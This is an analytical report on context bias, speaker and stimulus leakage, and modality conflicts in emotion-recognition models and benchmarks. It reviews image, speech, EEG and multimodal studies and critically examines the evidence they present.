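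Models could memorize an actor's face in a particular shot as well as the background. On NCAER-S, a model with only the face scored 42.6% and one with only the surroundings scored 41.2%, both far below the corresponding scores for Lee and colleagues' model on CAER-S. NCAER-S may not prevent memorization entirely, because it separates training and test data by clip but not by show, so the same actors and sets can appear in both.

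### Backdoor adjustment

Researchers have tried to correct context bias by changing the model instead of the data. In 2023, Yang and colleagues presented the Contextual Causal Intervention Module (CCIM), which can be added to existing models. It draws on backdoor adjustment, a statistical method for estimating the effect of one thing on another when a third, called a confounder, influences both. For an image X, an emotion Y and context types z, the adjustment is

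P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z)

Suppose annotators label people with folded arms "happy" 80% of the time at parties and 20% of the time in hospitals. Given a photograph of someone with folded arms at a party, an ordinary model would assign "happy" a probability of 80%. The adjusted estimate weights each setting by its share of the training photographs. If 30% show parties and 70% show hospitals, the estimate is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%, regardless of the setting in the photograph.

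CCIM approximates this calculation in four steps:

1. It blacks out the labelled person in each training photograph.
2. A scene-recognition network converts what remains into a list of numbers.
3. A clustering program groups similar backgrounds, into 256 groups for EMOTIC, and averages each group.
4. When the model processes a photograph, CCIM combines these averages, weighting each by how common the group is and how relevant it seems to the photograph. It adds the result to the model's own features just before the final prediction.

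Unlike the adjusted estimate for folded arms, the model's features still contain the background, so the model can still use the place as evidence. Yang and colleagues also ran a test that raises doubts about whether the adjustment causes the improvement in scores. The formula depends on P(z), the frequency of each context type. When they removed these frequencies from CCIM, the EMOT-Net model's score on EMOTIC fell only from 30.9 to 30.6, still well above its original 27.9.

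### Subtracting the context-only prediction

Several of the same researchers then proposed a second method, counterfactual emotion inference (CLEF). In *Robust Emotion Recognition in Context Debiasing*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue that context is useful when it helps a model interpret the person and harmful when the model predicts an emotion directly from it. CLEF tries to remove only the harmful effect.

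CLEF trains a separate branch to predict the emotion from the photograph with the person blacked out. It adds this branch's score to the main model's score, applies the sigmoid function to convert the sum into a value between 0 and 1, and takes the logarithm. When it labels a new photograph, CLEF repeats the calculation with the main model's score replaced by the same constant for every photograph. It then subtracts this second result, which represents what the background would predict by itself, from the first.

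The table works through an invented photograph of an unhappy guest at a party, with the fixed value set to 0.

| | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|
| Main model's score | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Background-only score | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Combined result | −0.05 | −0.97 |
| Result with the main score fixed at 0 | −0.13 | −1.31 |
| Combined result minus background-only result | 0.08 | 0.34 |

The subtraction changes the highest-scoring label from "happy" to "sad", because the main model found more evidence of sadness than would be expected from the party alone. But it also penalises any emotion that the background predicts, even when the prediction is correct. A mourner at a funeral needs stronger signs of grief to be labelled "sad" than the same person would need at a party.

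The background-only branch also serves as a partial-input test, because its input is the picture with the labelled person blacked out. On its own, it scored 19.6 on EMOTIC and labelled 62.9% of CAER-S pictures correctly, compared with about 14% for guessing among the seven labels. On CAER-S, it may be recognizing the clips the pictures came from.

### Gains on the standard test sets

Both methods raised the scores of every model the researchers added them to. The EMOTIC figures are mean average precision (mAP), and the CAER-S figures are percent accuracy.

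| Model | EMOTIC | + CCIM | + CLEF | CAER-S | + CCIM | + CLEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOT-Net | 27.9 | 30.9 | 31.7 | 74.5 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| CAER-Net | 23.9 | 26.5 | 27.4 | 73.5 | 74.8 | 75.9 |
| GNN-CNN | 28.2 | 31.7 | 32.2 | 77.2 | 78.7 | 79.5 |
| EmotiCon | 35.3 | 39.1 | 38.1 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 90.6 |

The CLEF paper says CLEF consistently outperforms CCIM, but it compares them only on EMOT-Net and CAER-Net. With EmotiCon, the strongest model in the table, CCIM did better on both datasets.

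The gains on EMOTIC also came from a few emotions. Adding CCIM to EMOT-Net raised its average precision by 37 points for anticipation, 19 for happiness and 17 for sympathy. For the other 23 emotions, the average gain was only 0.14 points, and the scores for fear, surprise and doubt fell by 7 to 13 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that context bias had affected anticipation and sympathy especially badly, and that CCIM may overcorrect emotions with few examples. But every model in the table scored between 52 and 64 for anticipation without these methods and between 82 and 96 with them. Such a large change might have another cause, such as a difference in scoring, and needs an independent check.

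Devi, Bohi and Kumar (2025) argue in *AGCD-Net* that CLEF's correction comes too late to separate useful context from misleading context. Their more recent method corrects the background before combining it with the face. The network makes an altered copy of the background features, treats the difference between the copy and the original as bias, and subtracts some of it, with the amount depending on the features of the face. However, the network learns how to alter the copy by training on the same labels as before, and nothing in this training ensures that the difference is misleading information.

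AGCD-Net correctly classified 90.65% of the CAER-S test images, compared with 90.27% for the same network without the correction, a difference of roughly 53 images out of about 14,000. Devi and colleagues tested it on the original CAER-S, four years after Le and colleagues reported the overlapping clips.

Newer image models may gain less from these corrections. In *A Controlled Study of CLIP-Based Body-Scene Fusion for Emotion Recognition in Context*, Abbas, Umair and Hameed (2026) processed the whole photograph with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Their system scored 34.5 on EMOTIC. Adding a simplified CCIM lowered this to 34.0, and a simplified CLEF didn't help either. They stress that these were not exact reproductions, so the results do not refute the earlier papers. For anticipation, their uncorrected system scored 58.3, which is typical of models without CCIM or CLEF.

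### Can a higher score show that a model is less biased?

A model that relies on the link between places and emotions will do well on any test set with the same link, so reducing that reliance might lower its score. Suppose the background suggests the right emotion in 90% of the test photographs. A correction that raises the model's accuracy on the remaining 10% from 30% to 60% adds 3 points to the overall score. If it also lowers accuracy on the first 90% by 4 points, the overall score falls by 0.6 points.

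A correction can also raise the score if it helps with misleading backgrounds without hurting performance on the others. But a higher score might come from something else the method added. CCIM, for example, gives a model features from a network trained on millions of pictures of places. When Yang and colleagues used a network trained to recognize objects instead, EMOT-Net's gain on EMOTIC fell from 3.0 points to 0.8. They take this as a sign that scenes represent the bias better than objects do. But the gain could also have fallen because CCIM helps simply by giving the model more information about the scene.

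Panda and colleagues had already shown in 2018 that bias can be invisible on the original test set. Their network distinguished sad pictures from others with 81.9% accuracy on Deep Emotion's test images. When they kept the sad pictures but took the others from different datasets, accuracy fell to 61.4%. The papers on CCIM and CLEF show some photographs whose labels the methods corrected, but the main evidence for CCIM, CLEF and AGCD-Net is higher scores on test sets drawn from the same sources as the training data. Separate scores for people whose emotions are unusual for the setting would be more informative.

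### The same person on five backgrounds

Replacing the background is a more direct test. *Mitigating Context Bias in Vision–Language Models via Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (Popescu, Florea and Florea, *Electronics*, 2025) used 254 photographs of actors expressing anger, fear, happiness or sadness with their whole bodies. The faces were blurred, but people still identified the emotion 92.5% of the time. Popescu and colleagues cut out each actor, pasted the figure onto five unrelated landscapes, and asked Google's Gemini what the person was feeling.

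Gemini gave the same answer on all five backgrounds for only 18 of the 254 poses, or 7%. When the researchers told it to ignore the background of any edited image, the number rose to 26, or 10%, an increase they consider too small to be meaningful. They conclude that Gemini relies too heavily on context.

The figure of 93% inconsistent poses lacks a baseline. Language models can give different answers to the same question, and a pose counts as consistent only if all five answers match. If Gemini gave its most common answer for a pose 60% of the time, regardless of the background, all five answers would match for about 8% of poses (0.6⁵), close to the 7% that Popescu and colleagues found. Showing Gemini the same picture five times would help determine how much of the variation comes from the background.

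Another of their experiments provides better evidence. They placed the actors on backgrounds that either matched or contradicted the emotion, and trained a classifier to infer the emotion from Gemini's descriptions. The classifier was right 90% of the time with matching backgrounds and 55% with contradictory ones. Random variation should affect both groups similarly, so the background probably influenced the descriptions. Without a plain background for comparison, it is unclear how much the matching backgrounds helped and how much the contradictory ones hurt. Asking Gemini to focus on the person in edited images raised accuracy on the contradictory backgrounds to 64%.

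Blurring faces also leaves a model with less evidence about the person. When Popescu and colleagues generated 15 pictures of clear, highly expressive faces in incongruous settings, such as an ecstatic woman at a funeral, Gemini described every emotion correctly. The test was small and the expressions exaggerated, but the result suggests that the background matters most when the expression is hard to make out.

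The researchers then built their own system, which also receives the positions of the actor's joints and a description of any mismatch between person and scene. It reached 96% accuracy, but they had trained and tested it on pictures whose backgrounds contradicted the emotion. This creates a new shortcut, because the system can learn to rule out the emotion the background suggests. It might do worse on an ordinary photograph of a happy person at a party.

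### When a funeral is evidence and when it is a shortcut

Researchers disagree about whether a link between places and emotions is a flaw. Kosti and colleagues found that people on ski slopes in EMOTIC often had the labels "anticipation" or "excitement", and that people in jail cells seemed to have little control. They call these patterns common-sense knowledge that a model could learn. Yang and colleagues treat similar patterns as harmful bias.

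Both descriptions can be right, because a dataset can exaggerate a real link. The formula from the beginning of this report for combining a situation with a face shows how. In the funeral example, 15% of people in general and 70% of people at funerals were sad. Suppose that only 2% of people who are laughing are sad. For someone laughing at a funeral, the formula raises the chance of sadness from 2% to 21%, so the person is still probably not sad. Now suppose that 99% of the people at funerals in a dataset are labeled "sad", perhaps because the researchers searched for "sad funeral". A model that learned this figure would put the chance at 92%, because it would give far too much weight to a valid cue.

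On this view, a model should still use the funeral as a cue but give it the correct weight. Panda and colleagues make a similar point about balloons, which do tend to accompany happiness. They ask for some sad balloon pictures, not as many as happy ones, so that a model can learn that exceptions exist. The right proportion is hard to determine because even an unbiased sample of photographs would overrepresent the moments that people choose to photograph.

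Whether relying on the background is a mistake also depends on what the label is meant to record. EMOTIC's labels record only apparent emotions, as *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) stresses, so a model that answers "sad" just because the photo shows a funeral is correct if the annotator did the same. It may still be wrong about what the person felt, for example if they barely knew the deceased.

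A place is also weaker evidence of emotion than an event. We can infer less about someone's feelings from their being in a hospital than from their having just met their newborn daughter there, although the picture may not show the event. Another EMOTIC photograph shows two children in the same setting. One has chocolate and seems happy, while the other has an apple and seems annoyed. As in the VEATIC clips with two rated characters, a model that relies on the background can't distinguish the two people's emotions. To label the children correctly from the situation, it has to infer which food each child got and which they wanted. EMOTIC has more labelled people than photographs, so researchers could collect the pictures in which two people have different labels and score models on those separately.

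## Speech and brain recordings in which models recognise the speaker or the film clip

When researchers split CAER-S so that no television clip had frames in both the training and test sets, one image model's accuracy fell from 90% to 48%. Speech and brain recordings have similar leakage. A speech model may do well because it trained on other recordings of the test speakers, and a model of brain activity may do so because it trained on other people's responses to the same film clips. Two studies from October 2026 tried to measure how much these advantages raise accuracy.

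### Why random splits mix the speakers

*The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)* (Livingstone and Russo, 2018) describes a speech dataset recorded with 24 professional actors in Toronto. Each actor spoke two sentences, "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door", in eight emotional tones. The words do not indicate the emotion, so a model has to use the voice, which is an overt cue. Even a perfect score would not show that the model can reason about a situation.

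Each actor recorded 60 spoken clips, with two takes of each combination of sentence, emotion and intensity, according to *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli*. If researchers randomly assign 80% of the clips to training, the training set will contain about 48 clips from each actor. It will also contain the other take of roughly four in five test clips.

A model can learn how a particular actor sounds when she is angry. If she shouts, this helps it label her other angry clips, but not those of an actor whose anger is quiet and cold. The speaker's identity alone is not enough to infer the label, because every actor performs every emotion.

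Researchers have known about this problem for years. *Emotion Recognition from Speech* (2019) describes random splitting as a form of data leakage. Yet *EMO-SUPERB* (2024) notes that half of the earlier studies of IEMOCAP, which has only ten speakers, split the recordings at random.

### Seven speech models on familiar and unfamiliar speakers

Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, retrained seven models from five published papers, first with a random split and then with different speakers in the training and test sets. They used RAVDESS, the German dataset EMO-DB (10 speakers) and the British dataset SAVEE (4 speakers). The table shows accuracy with the random split, then with separate speakers. Random guessing would score 12.5% on RAVDESS and 14.3% on the other two.

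| Model | RAVDESS | EMO-DB | SAVEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2 with a small classifier | 85% → 71% | 97% → 90% | 84% → 59% |
| EmoFormer | 92% → 55% | 93% → 64% | 89% → 30% |
| Convolutional network | 85% → 37% | 93% → 55% | 88% → 25% |
| Convolutional network with LSTM | 83% → 41% | 92% → 55% | 84% → 25% |
| Convolutional network with GRU | 82% → 38% | 92% → 53% | 83% → 29% |
| Recurrent network with attention | 74% → 52% | 79% → 60% | 64% → 33% |
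| Vision transformer | 52% → 39% | 62% → 53% | 55% → 33% |

Accuracy fell in all 21 comparisons, by 7 to 63 percentage points. Baah-Mensah and Owusu conclude that most of the published performance on acted datasets comes from recognizing speakers. The drops are large enough that results from random splits are a poor guide to performance on new speakers, but familiarity with the speakers is probably not the only cause of the drops.

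EmoFormer and the three convolutional networks also trained on altered copies of the recordings, such as ones with a higher pitch or slower tempo. The original researchers had made these copies before splitting the data, so a test clip could be an altered version of a training clip. In the test with separate speakers, Baah-Mensah and Owusu altered only the training clips. The four models trained on altered copies lost an average of 43 points on RAVDESS, 36 on EMO-DB and 59 on SAVEE. The three models trained without them lost 17, 11 and 26. The two groups differ in other ways, but the copies may account for much of the gap.

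Results on a fourth dataset, EARS, support the same conclusion. It has 749 clips from 107 speakers, or exactly seven each, presumably one for each of its seven emotions. If so, each speaker has only one angry clip, and a model tested on that clip could not have learned from another how the speaker sounds when angry. EmoFormer's accuracy still fell from 80% to 50% when no speaker was in both the training and test sets. Training on altered copies or other segments of the test recordings would explain this drop better than familiarity with the speaker.

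Another weakness of the SAVEE results is that Baah-Mensah and Owusu trained on only two of the four speakers, because they used one for testing and another to decide when to stop training. A model trained on two people might do badly on a new speaker even if it had not memorized either of them.

Some of the original studies had already avoided the problem. The wav2vec2 model had a reported accuracy of 75.7% on RAVDESS when different speakers were used for training and testing, and a higher reported accuracy when statistics from the test speakers' recordings were also used.

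### A controlled test on depression

Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of familiar speakers more cleanly in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, a study of depression rather than emotion. They built two training sets of 5,117 speech segments each. Only one included segments from the 38 test speakers. They used the same test set for both, and none of its segments appeared in training.

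A model based on wav2vec 2.0 classified speakers as depressed or not depressed with 97.7% accuracy when its training data included the test speakers, and 58.7% when it did not. In the full dataset, 133 of 189 participants were not depressed. If the test set had a similar mix, always predicting "not depressed" would be about 70% accurate, so the model may have learned almost nothing that applied to new people.

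This drop is a poor estimate of the one to expect in emotion recognition. Each participant gave one interview and has one label, so a model that recognizes the voice can repeat the label it saw in training. In RAVDESS, a model that recognizes the actor would still have to work out which of eight emotions the actor was performing.

### Speaker information that a model has and speaker information that it uses

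Baah-Mensah and Owusu suggest that wav2vec2 kept the largest share of its accuracy because its earlier training on unlabelled speech had removed most traces of the speaker, though they say this needs more testing. They did not run a probe for speaker identity, so their results don't show how much speaker information each model's representation contains.

Other evidence makes that explanation unlikely. Yeh and colleagues could identify the speaker from wav2vec 2.0's original representation 95.9% of the time, while guessing would be right 2.6% of the time. *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025) probed 11 speech models and found that the deep layers of larger ones recover information that distinguishes speakers. The wav2vec2 model may have held up better because Baah-Mensah and Owusu kept its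 main network fixed and trained only a small classifier, which had less capacity to memorize individual voices.

Yeh and colleagues' results for three versions of their model show that a model can contain information about the speaker without using it much.

| Version | Speaker identified | Depression accuracy, familiar speakers | Depression accuracy, new speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main network fixed | 95.9% | 76.8% | 54.1% |
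| Main network retrained | 91.0% | 97.7% | 58.7% |
| Retrained to hide the speaker | 67.3% | 94.8% | 62.4% |

The speaker was easiest to identify in the first version, but testing on familiar speakers raised its accuracy by only 23 points, compared with 39 for the second. Retraining apparently taught the model to connect information about the speaker with the labels, but did not add any such information.

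Hiding the speaker's identity from an emotion model is difficult. *SISER* (Choi, Kang and Kim, 2026) attempts this on IEMOCAP by training one network to identify the speaker while the emotion model learns to make that network rate every speaker as equally likely. The paper reports that average recall on new speakers rose from 56.5% to 60.6%. In development checks on one speaker at a time, however, the ten scores average 59.6% with the method and 59.2% without it. The paper gives the first average as 62.7%, which doesn't match its own figures, so the benefit is uncertain.

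Removing all trace of the speaker would probably remove emotional cues too, because pitch and rhythm help to identify both. Cai, Li Xinyuan and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy versus Emotion Preservation Trade-offs in Emotion-Preserving Speaker Anonymization*, transcribed recordings and had a speech synthesizer read the transcripts in a random person's voice and style. A speaker-verification system's error rate rose from 5% to 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but an emotion recognizer's average recall on four emotions fell from 70% to 34%.

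### When everyone watched the same clips

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity in the brain through electrodes on the scalp. To collect EEG data on emotion, researchers usually show people film clips chosen to evoke particular feelings. *A Large Finer-grained Affective Computing EEG Dataset* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents the FACED dataset, which contains recordings from 123 people who watched the same 28 clips. Three clips were chosen for each of eight emotions, and the other four were neutral.

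Researchers often train a model on some participants and test it on the others. This prevents the model from recognising a person's brain activity, but the test participants watched the same clips as the training participants. A sudden explosion in a clip, for example, will produce a response to the noise in most viewers' brains at the same moment. A model that learns this pattern can identify the clip and give the emotion assigned to it, even for a viewer who felt nothing.

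Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, tested whether three published models, CLISA, MSHCL and DAEST, rely on recognising the film clip. All three are trained to treat two people's brain responses to the same clip as similar. This is meant to make the models ignore differences between people, but a model can also succeed at it by learning to recognise clips. Xu and Plataniotis did not test whether this training method causes the shortcut.

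The study used FACED with two sets of labels. FACED-9 keeps all nine categories, while FACED-2 leaves out the neutral clips and labels the rest "positive" or "negative". The study also used SEED, in which 15 people watched 15 clips in each of three sessions.

### A probe for the clip

The first test used a stimulus-identity probe to predict from the model's representation which clip a person was watching. Xu and Plataniotis trained the probe on some participants and tested it on others.

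FACED-2 has 24 clips, so guessing would score 1/24, or 4.2%. But a probe could do better than that without any information specific to the clip. If the representation revealed only that the label was "positive", the probe could rule out the 12 negative clips and guess among the rest. Its accuracy could then reach 1/12, or 8.3%. This is the class-only ceiling, the highest score possible for a representation that contains the emotion class and nothing else. With equal numbers of recordings per clip, the ceiling is

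number of emotion classes / number of clips

The probes scored 27.0% for MSHCL, 38.1% for CLISA and 58.5% for DAEST. All three are far above the ceiling, so the representations must contain information about individual clips.

The evidence from FACED-9 is weaker. Each emotion has only three or four clips, so a model that recognised only the emotion could often pick the right clip by chance. Xu and Plataniotis put the ceiling for such a model at 33.3%, although their formula gives 9/28, or 32.1%, because the neutral category has an extra clip. DAEST's probe scored 55.3%, but CLISA's scored only 36.4% and MSHCL's 25.5%.

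A model's features can carry information about the clip even when the score is below the ceiling, because the ceiling assumes the emotion is always identified correctly. MSHCL identified the emotion only 47% of the time on FACED-9. If its features encoded only the emotion, a probe would find the right clip about 16% of the time (0.47 / 3). The probe found it 25.5% of the time, although this comparison is rough because the 47% and 25.5% come from different classifiers.

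### Categories that have nothing to do with emotion

Xu and Plataniotis also used a pseudo-category test, in which the classifier learns arbitrary groups of clips. On FACED-2, they made 12 groups, each with one positive and one negative clip. Evidence that a viewer felt something pleasant would not help the classifier choose a group, since every group has one pleasant clip.

Xu and Plataniotis tested the classifiers on new people watching either clips from the training data or new clips. A new clip's group is arbitrary and cannot be inferred from the clip, so the expected accuracy on new clips is 8.3%. The classifiers did 19 to 25 percentage points better on the familiar clips. On FACED-9, the advantage was 6 points for CLISA, 13 for DAEST and 22 for MSHCL, which is better evidence of clip information than the probe gave. On SEED, it was 39 points for CLISA and 47 for DAEST. They left out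 MSHCL because they could not reproduce its published accuracy on SEED.

They interpret these results as evidence that the emotion classifier uses the clip's identity. But the classifier in this test had learned to predict the arbitrary groups, so it had to use information about the clips. A classifier that learns to predict emotions from the same representation might use other information instead.

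### Accuracy on new clips

To find out how much the emotion predictions depended on familiar clips, Xu and Plataniotis retrained the emotion classifiers without some of the clips. They then tested the classifiers on new people watching either the clips used in training or the ones left out. As a control, they repeated the procedure with shuffled training labels, which contain no information about emotion. The table shows the results on FACED-2, where guessing would score 50%.

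| Model | Familiar clips | New clips | New clips, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 71.7% | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| MSHCL | 76.4% | 74.0% | 58.4% |
| DAEST | 81.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% |

The control should have scored about 50%. It scored higher because all three methods save the classifier at several stages of training and keep the version that scores best on the test data. This is another form of leakage, and it inflates scores more when the test set is small.

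On new clips, CLISA and DAEST did about as well with meaningless labels as with the real ones, so there is no sign that they could tell even pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones. MSHCL did 16 points better with the real labels, so it had probably learned something that applied to other clips.

Xu and Plataniotis use the control to correct the drops between familiar and new clips. The correction increases the drop from 11.5 to 17.9 points for CLISA, from 2.4 to 5.4 for MSHCL and from 20.8 to 26.1 for DAEST. The correction assumes that choosing the best stage helps a working classifier as much as a useless one. They consider the corrected figures minimum estimates, because the main networks had trained on every clip, including those that were new to the final classifiers.

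DAEST had the largest corrected drop, 44 points on FACED-9. This drop is harder to interpret because removing any of an emotion's three clips leaves at most two for training. The new clips in each test also came only from emotions that had lost training clips, and the classifier may have become less likely to choose those emotions. Some of the drop could therefore reflect the shortage of training clips instead of memorization. On SEED, CLISA and DAEST each lost about 12 points.

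On FACED-2, MSHCL and DAEST had almost the same advantage in the pseudo-category test, at 23.9 and 24.5 points, but DAEST's emotion accuracy fell much further on new clips. Although both representations contained information about the clips, DAEST's emotion classifier seems to have relied on it far more.

### What the viewers said they felt

In FACED, the label records the emotion that the researchers expected a clip to evoke. On average, viewers rated each group of clips highest for the intended emotion, but individual viewers can react differently. If someone finds a comedy clip dull, the label is still "amusement", and a model that recognises the clip and predicts "amusement" is scored as correct even though it is wrong about that person.

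The participants also rated how strongly they had felt each of the eight emotions. Researchers could select viewers whose ratings contradicted the clip's label and check whether a model's predictions matched the ratings or the label. Xu and Plataniotis do not report such a test. They recommend adding datasets such as DEAP, whose labels come from the participants' own ratings. This would help, but clip identity could still predict the labels if most viewers reacted to a clip similarly.

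Studies still commonly split participants between training and test sets without also splitting the film clips. *STHMA*, a recent EEG model, was trained on 80 of the FACED participants and tested on 23 others who had watched the same clips.

### Memorization on a hidden-emotion leaderboard

In June 2026, the winners of a competition on hidden emotion warned that their improvement might come from memorization. The task, which Chen, Schuller and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 3rd Challenge on Human Behavior Analysis for Emotion Understanding (MiGA) 2025*, is to predict from a muted post-match interview whether a tennis player won or lost. The label is the match result, a covert contextual cue that the video leaves out. It may not match the player's feelings.

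Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Feature Engineering and Learning Strategies*, scored 76.9%, up from the previous year's winning score of 69.2%. They didn't have the test labels, so they used Google's Gemini to predict them and added the test interviews, with the predicted labels, to their training data. They then improved these labels by taking a vote among several of their models, and repeated the process. They also submitted predictions to the competition's public leaderboard and used the scores to adjust the system.

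Their main evidence of memorization comes from a classifier that used features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model. It scored over 80% on the training data but only about 50% on the test data, which shows that it had memorized its training examples. This memorization can't explain the higher leaderboard score, though, because Guo and colleagues found that the DINOv2 features contributed almost nothing to the final system. The low test score is also puzzling, because *Weak to Strong* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the previous winning entry, reported 68.3% with DINOv2.

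Another of their results fits the warning better. A model that memorized the guessed labels would be exactly as accurate as the guesses. As the guesses improved from 64% to 69% and then 74% accuracy, a classifier based on the video model X-CLIP scored 65%, 71% and 74%, and the best combined system scored 70%, 73% and 77%. Memorizing better guesses could explain most of the combined system's improvement between rounds, but not why it was 3 to 6 points more accurate than the guesses.

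Tuning to the leaderboard could account for some of those points. Guo and colleagues used the leaderboard's feedback to decide what share of the players to label as winners. Wang and colleagues also held out no data to check their model, and chose settings such as training length based on leaderboard scores.

The test set is also small. The detailed scores in both papers are all multiples of 1/104, which implies 104 interviews. The rise from 69.2% to 76.9% then means eight more interviews classified correctly, and the technique that Guo and colleagues credit with the largest gain accounts for one of them. They did not test the finished system on new interviews, so it is unknown how much of the improvement would remain without leaderboard feedback.

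## Clips in which words, voice and face disagree

Ines phones her friend Jonas to tell him she has been promoted. "I'm so happy for you," he says in a flat voice. A model that uses only the transcript will answer "happiness", while one that uses only the voice will probably answer "neutral" or "sadness". If Jonas had sounded delighted, both models would have answered "happiness", and their answers would not have shown which cue each one used.

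Most evaluations of speech models use clips whose words and voice agree, as Corrêa, Lima and colleagues note in *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (2025). They made a set in which the words and voice of most clips conflict. GPT-4.5 wrote 104 angry, happy, sad or neutral sentences, and three speech synthesizers read each one in an angry, a happy, a sad and a neutral voice. The researchers told four models to name the emotion from the tone of voice and ignore the meaning of the words. The table covers sentences that name the emotion, read by the synthesizer whose emotions people recognized best. The last row shows a system trained to recognize emotion from sound.

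| Model | Answer matches the voice | Answer matches the words |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 26.2% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 26.2% | 98.7% |
| DeSTA2 | 25.6% | 95.5% |
| SALMONN | 26.9% | 80.9% |
| Sound-only system | 48.0% | 31.4% |

Words and voice agree in a quarter of these clips, so a model that always followed the words would match the voice 25% of the time. The four models matched it only slightly more often. The share of SALMONN's answers that matched the words fell to 23.7% when sentences implied an emotion without naming it, so it may have been responding to words like "happy" more than to the meaning of the sentence.

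Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, used existing datasets to compare clips where words and voice agree and clips where they conflict. When they agreed, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.8% from the transcript alone and 40.2% with the sound added. On sarcastic clips, it scored 42.6% with both transcript and sound, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 39.0%.

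### EmoMM: adding the face

*EmoMM* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, Findings of ACL 2026) extended these tests to video. Its benchmark has 2,000 Chinese and 2,000 English clips, labelled on a five-level scale from negative to positive instead of with emotions such as anger. Each clip has separate labels for the transcript, the sound and the picture, and a combined label for the whole clip. The Chinese dataset already included all four. For the English clips, five annotators added the three separate labels. They labelled all the transcripts first, then all the sound, then the muted videos, to keep one cue from influencing their judgement of another.

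Sun and colleagues sorted the clips into three subsets:

- In the aligned subset, the words, voice and picture all have the same polarity (positive, neutral or negative) as the combined label.
- In the conflict subset, at least one of them does not.
- The missing subset contains three copies of each clip, one without the words, one without the voice and one without the picture.

No speaker appears in both the training and test sets, which prevents speaker leakage. The table shows accuracy, and random guessing would score 20%. CHASE is the paper's method for adjusting a model's attention.

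| Model | Aligned | Conflict | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.9% | 56.2% | 56.1% |
| VITA-1.5 | 53.1% | 47.8% | 42.8% |
| VITA-1.5 with CHASE | 53.8% | 53.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.1% | 46.5% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni with CHASE | 53.2% | 51.3% | 49.3% |
| Video-SALMONN 2 | 49.1% | 41.3% | 40.7% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 27.6% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Video-LLaMA2.1 | 23.9% | 25.8% | 21.6% |

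Gemini 3 Pro lost less than four points on conflicting clips, perhaps partly because many of the conflicts are mild. Judging from the overall scores, about two-thirds of the complete test clips count as conflicts. Half of the Chinese clips are conflicts by design, so more than 80% of the English clips must be conflicts too. Many of these probably combine something like a neutral face with mildly positive words, which a viewer might not notice as a conflict.

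### Why video counted for little

Sun and colleagues measured each cue's contribution by adding it to every combination of the other cues and averaging the change in accuracy. Video's share of the total was 33.3% on aligned clips and 20.8% on conflicting ones, a drop they call "video contribution collapse". They also examined clips in which exactly one cue contradicted the combined label. The model got the polarity right 86% of the time when the words supported the label and 71% when the video did.

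Their explanation is that a model divides video into far more units than speech or text, most of which show background, so little of the model's attention goes to the face. When they masked everything except the person, adding video to the words and voice improved performance on conflicting clips, whereas adding unmasked video had made it worse.

The labels may also contribute. In the English clips, the combined label agreed more closely with the transcript label (0.80) than with the picture label (0.65), where 1 is perfect agreement. Even a model that weights every cue correctly therefore has less to gain from the picture than from the transcript in these clips. In the Chinese clips, the picture label agreed with the combined label slightly better than the transcript label did, so comparing video's share in the two languages would help separate these explanations.

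An earlier benchmark also found that models make too little use of the picture. In *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), Emotion-LLaMA scored 12% lower on film and television clips where only the picture matched the correct emotion than on clips where only the sound did.

CHASE trains a small network to detect conflicts and estimate which cues to trust. It then shifts the main model's attention toward those cues and toward the most informative parts of the picture. This raised accuracy on conflicting clips by about five points for both models. Shifting attention at random lowered accuracy slightly, so the direction mattered. Most of the gain came from rebalancing the three cues, since removing the component that emphasizes parts of the picture lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points and left macro-F1 unchanged.

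The small network had trained on EmoMM's own labels and the original models had not, so some of the gain may come from learning which cue usually matches the combined label in this dataset. On aligned clips, Qwen2.5-Omni's macro-F1 fell from 44.3% to 39.6% with CHASE, even though its accuracy rose. CHASE also requires access to a model's internals, so it can't be used on models available only through an API.

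### VoxParity: identifying a cue and acting on it

A wrong answer in EmoMM doesn't show whether the model missed a cue or detected it and gave it too little weight. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, separates these possibilities with VoxParity, a set of 183 simulated phone calls run on 28 voice systems in September 2026. Each call has at least two recordings with the same words but a difference in the caller's delivery or the background sounds. The difference usually changes what the system should do. In one call, a customer says, "Oh yeah, sign me up for that, sounds amazing." The system should start the enrolment if the customer is sincere and record a refusal if sarcastic.

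Systems listened to a call, chose an action from a menu, and answered a multiple-choice question about what was audible. If a system identifies the customer's sarcasm but enrols the customer anyway, it has detected the cue but acted on the literal words.

Most systems also chose an action from the written transcript, to show whether the sound had changed their decisions. Decisions can also change because a system mishears a word, so Mangla used a comparison pipeline in which one program transcribes the call and a language model reads only the text. A system's gain from the sound is

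(A − T) − (A₀ − T₀)

where A and T are the system's scores with audio and with the transcript, and A₀ and T₀ are the pipeline's. The gain was 0.23 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, on a scale where a perfect score is 1. Only 11 of the 23 systems that could take this test had a statistically significant gain.

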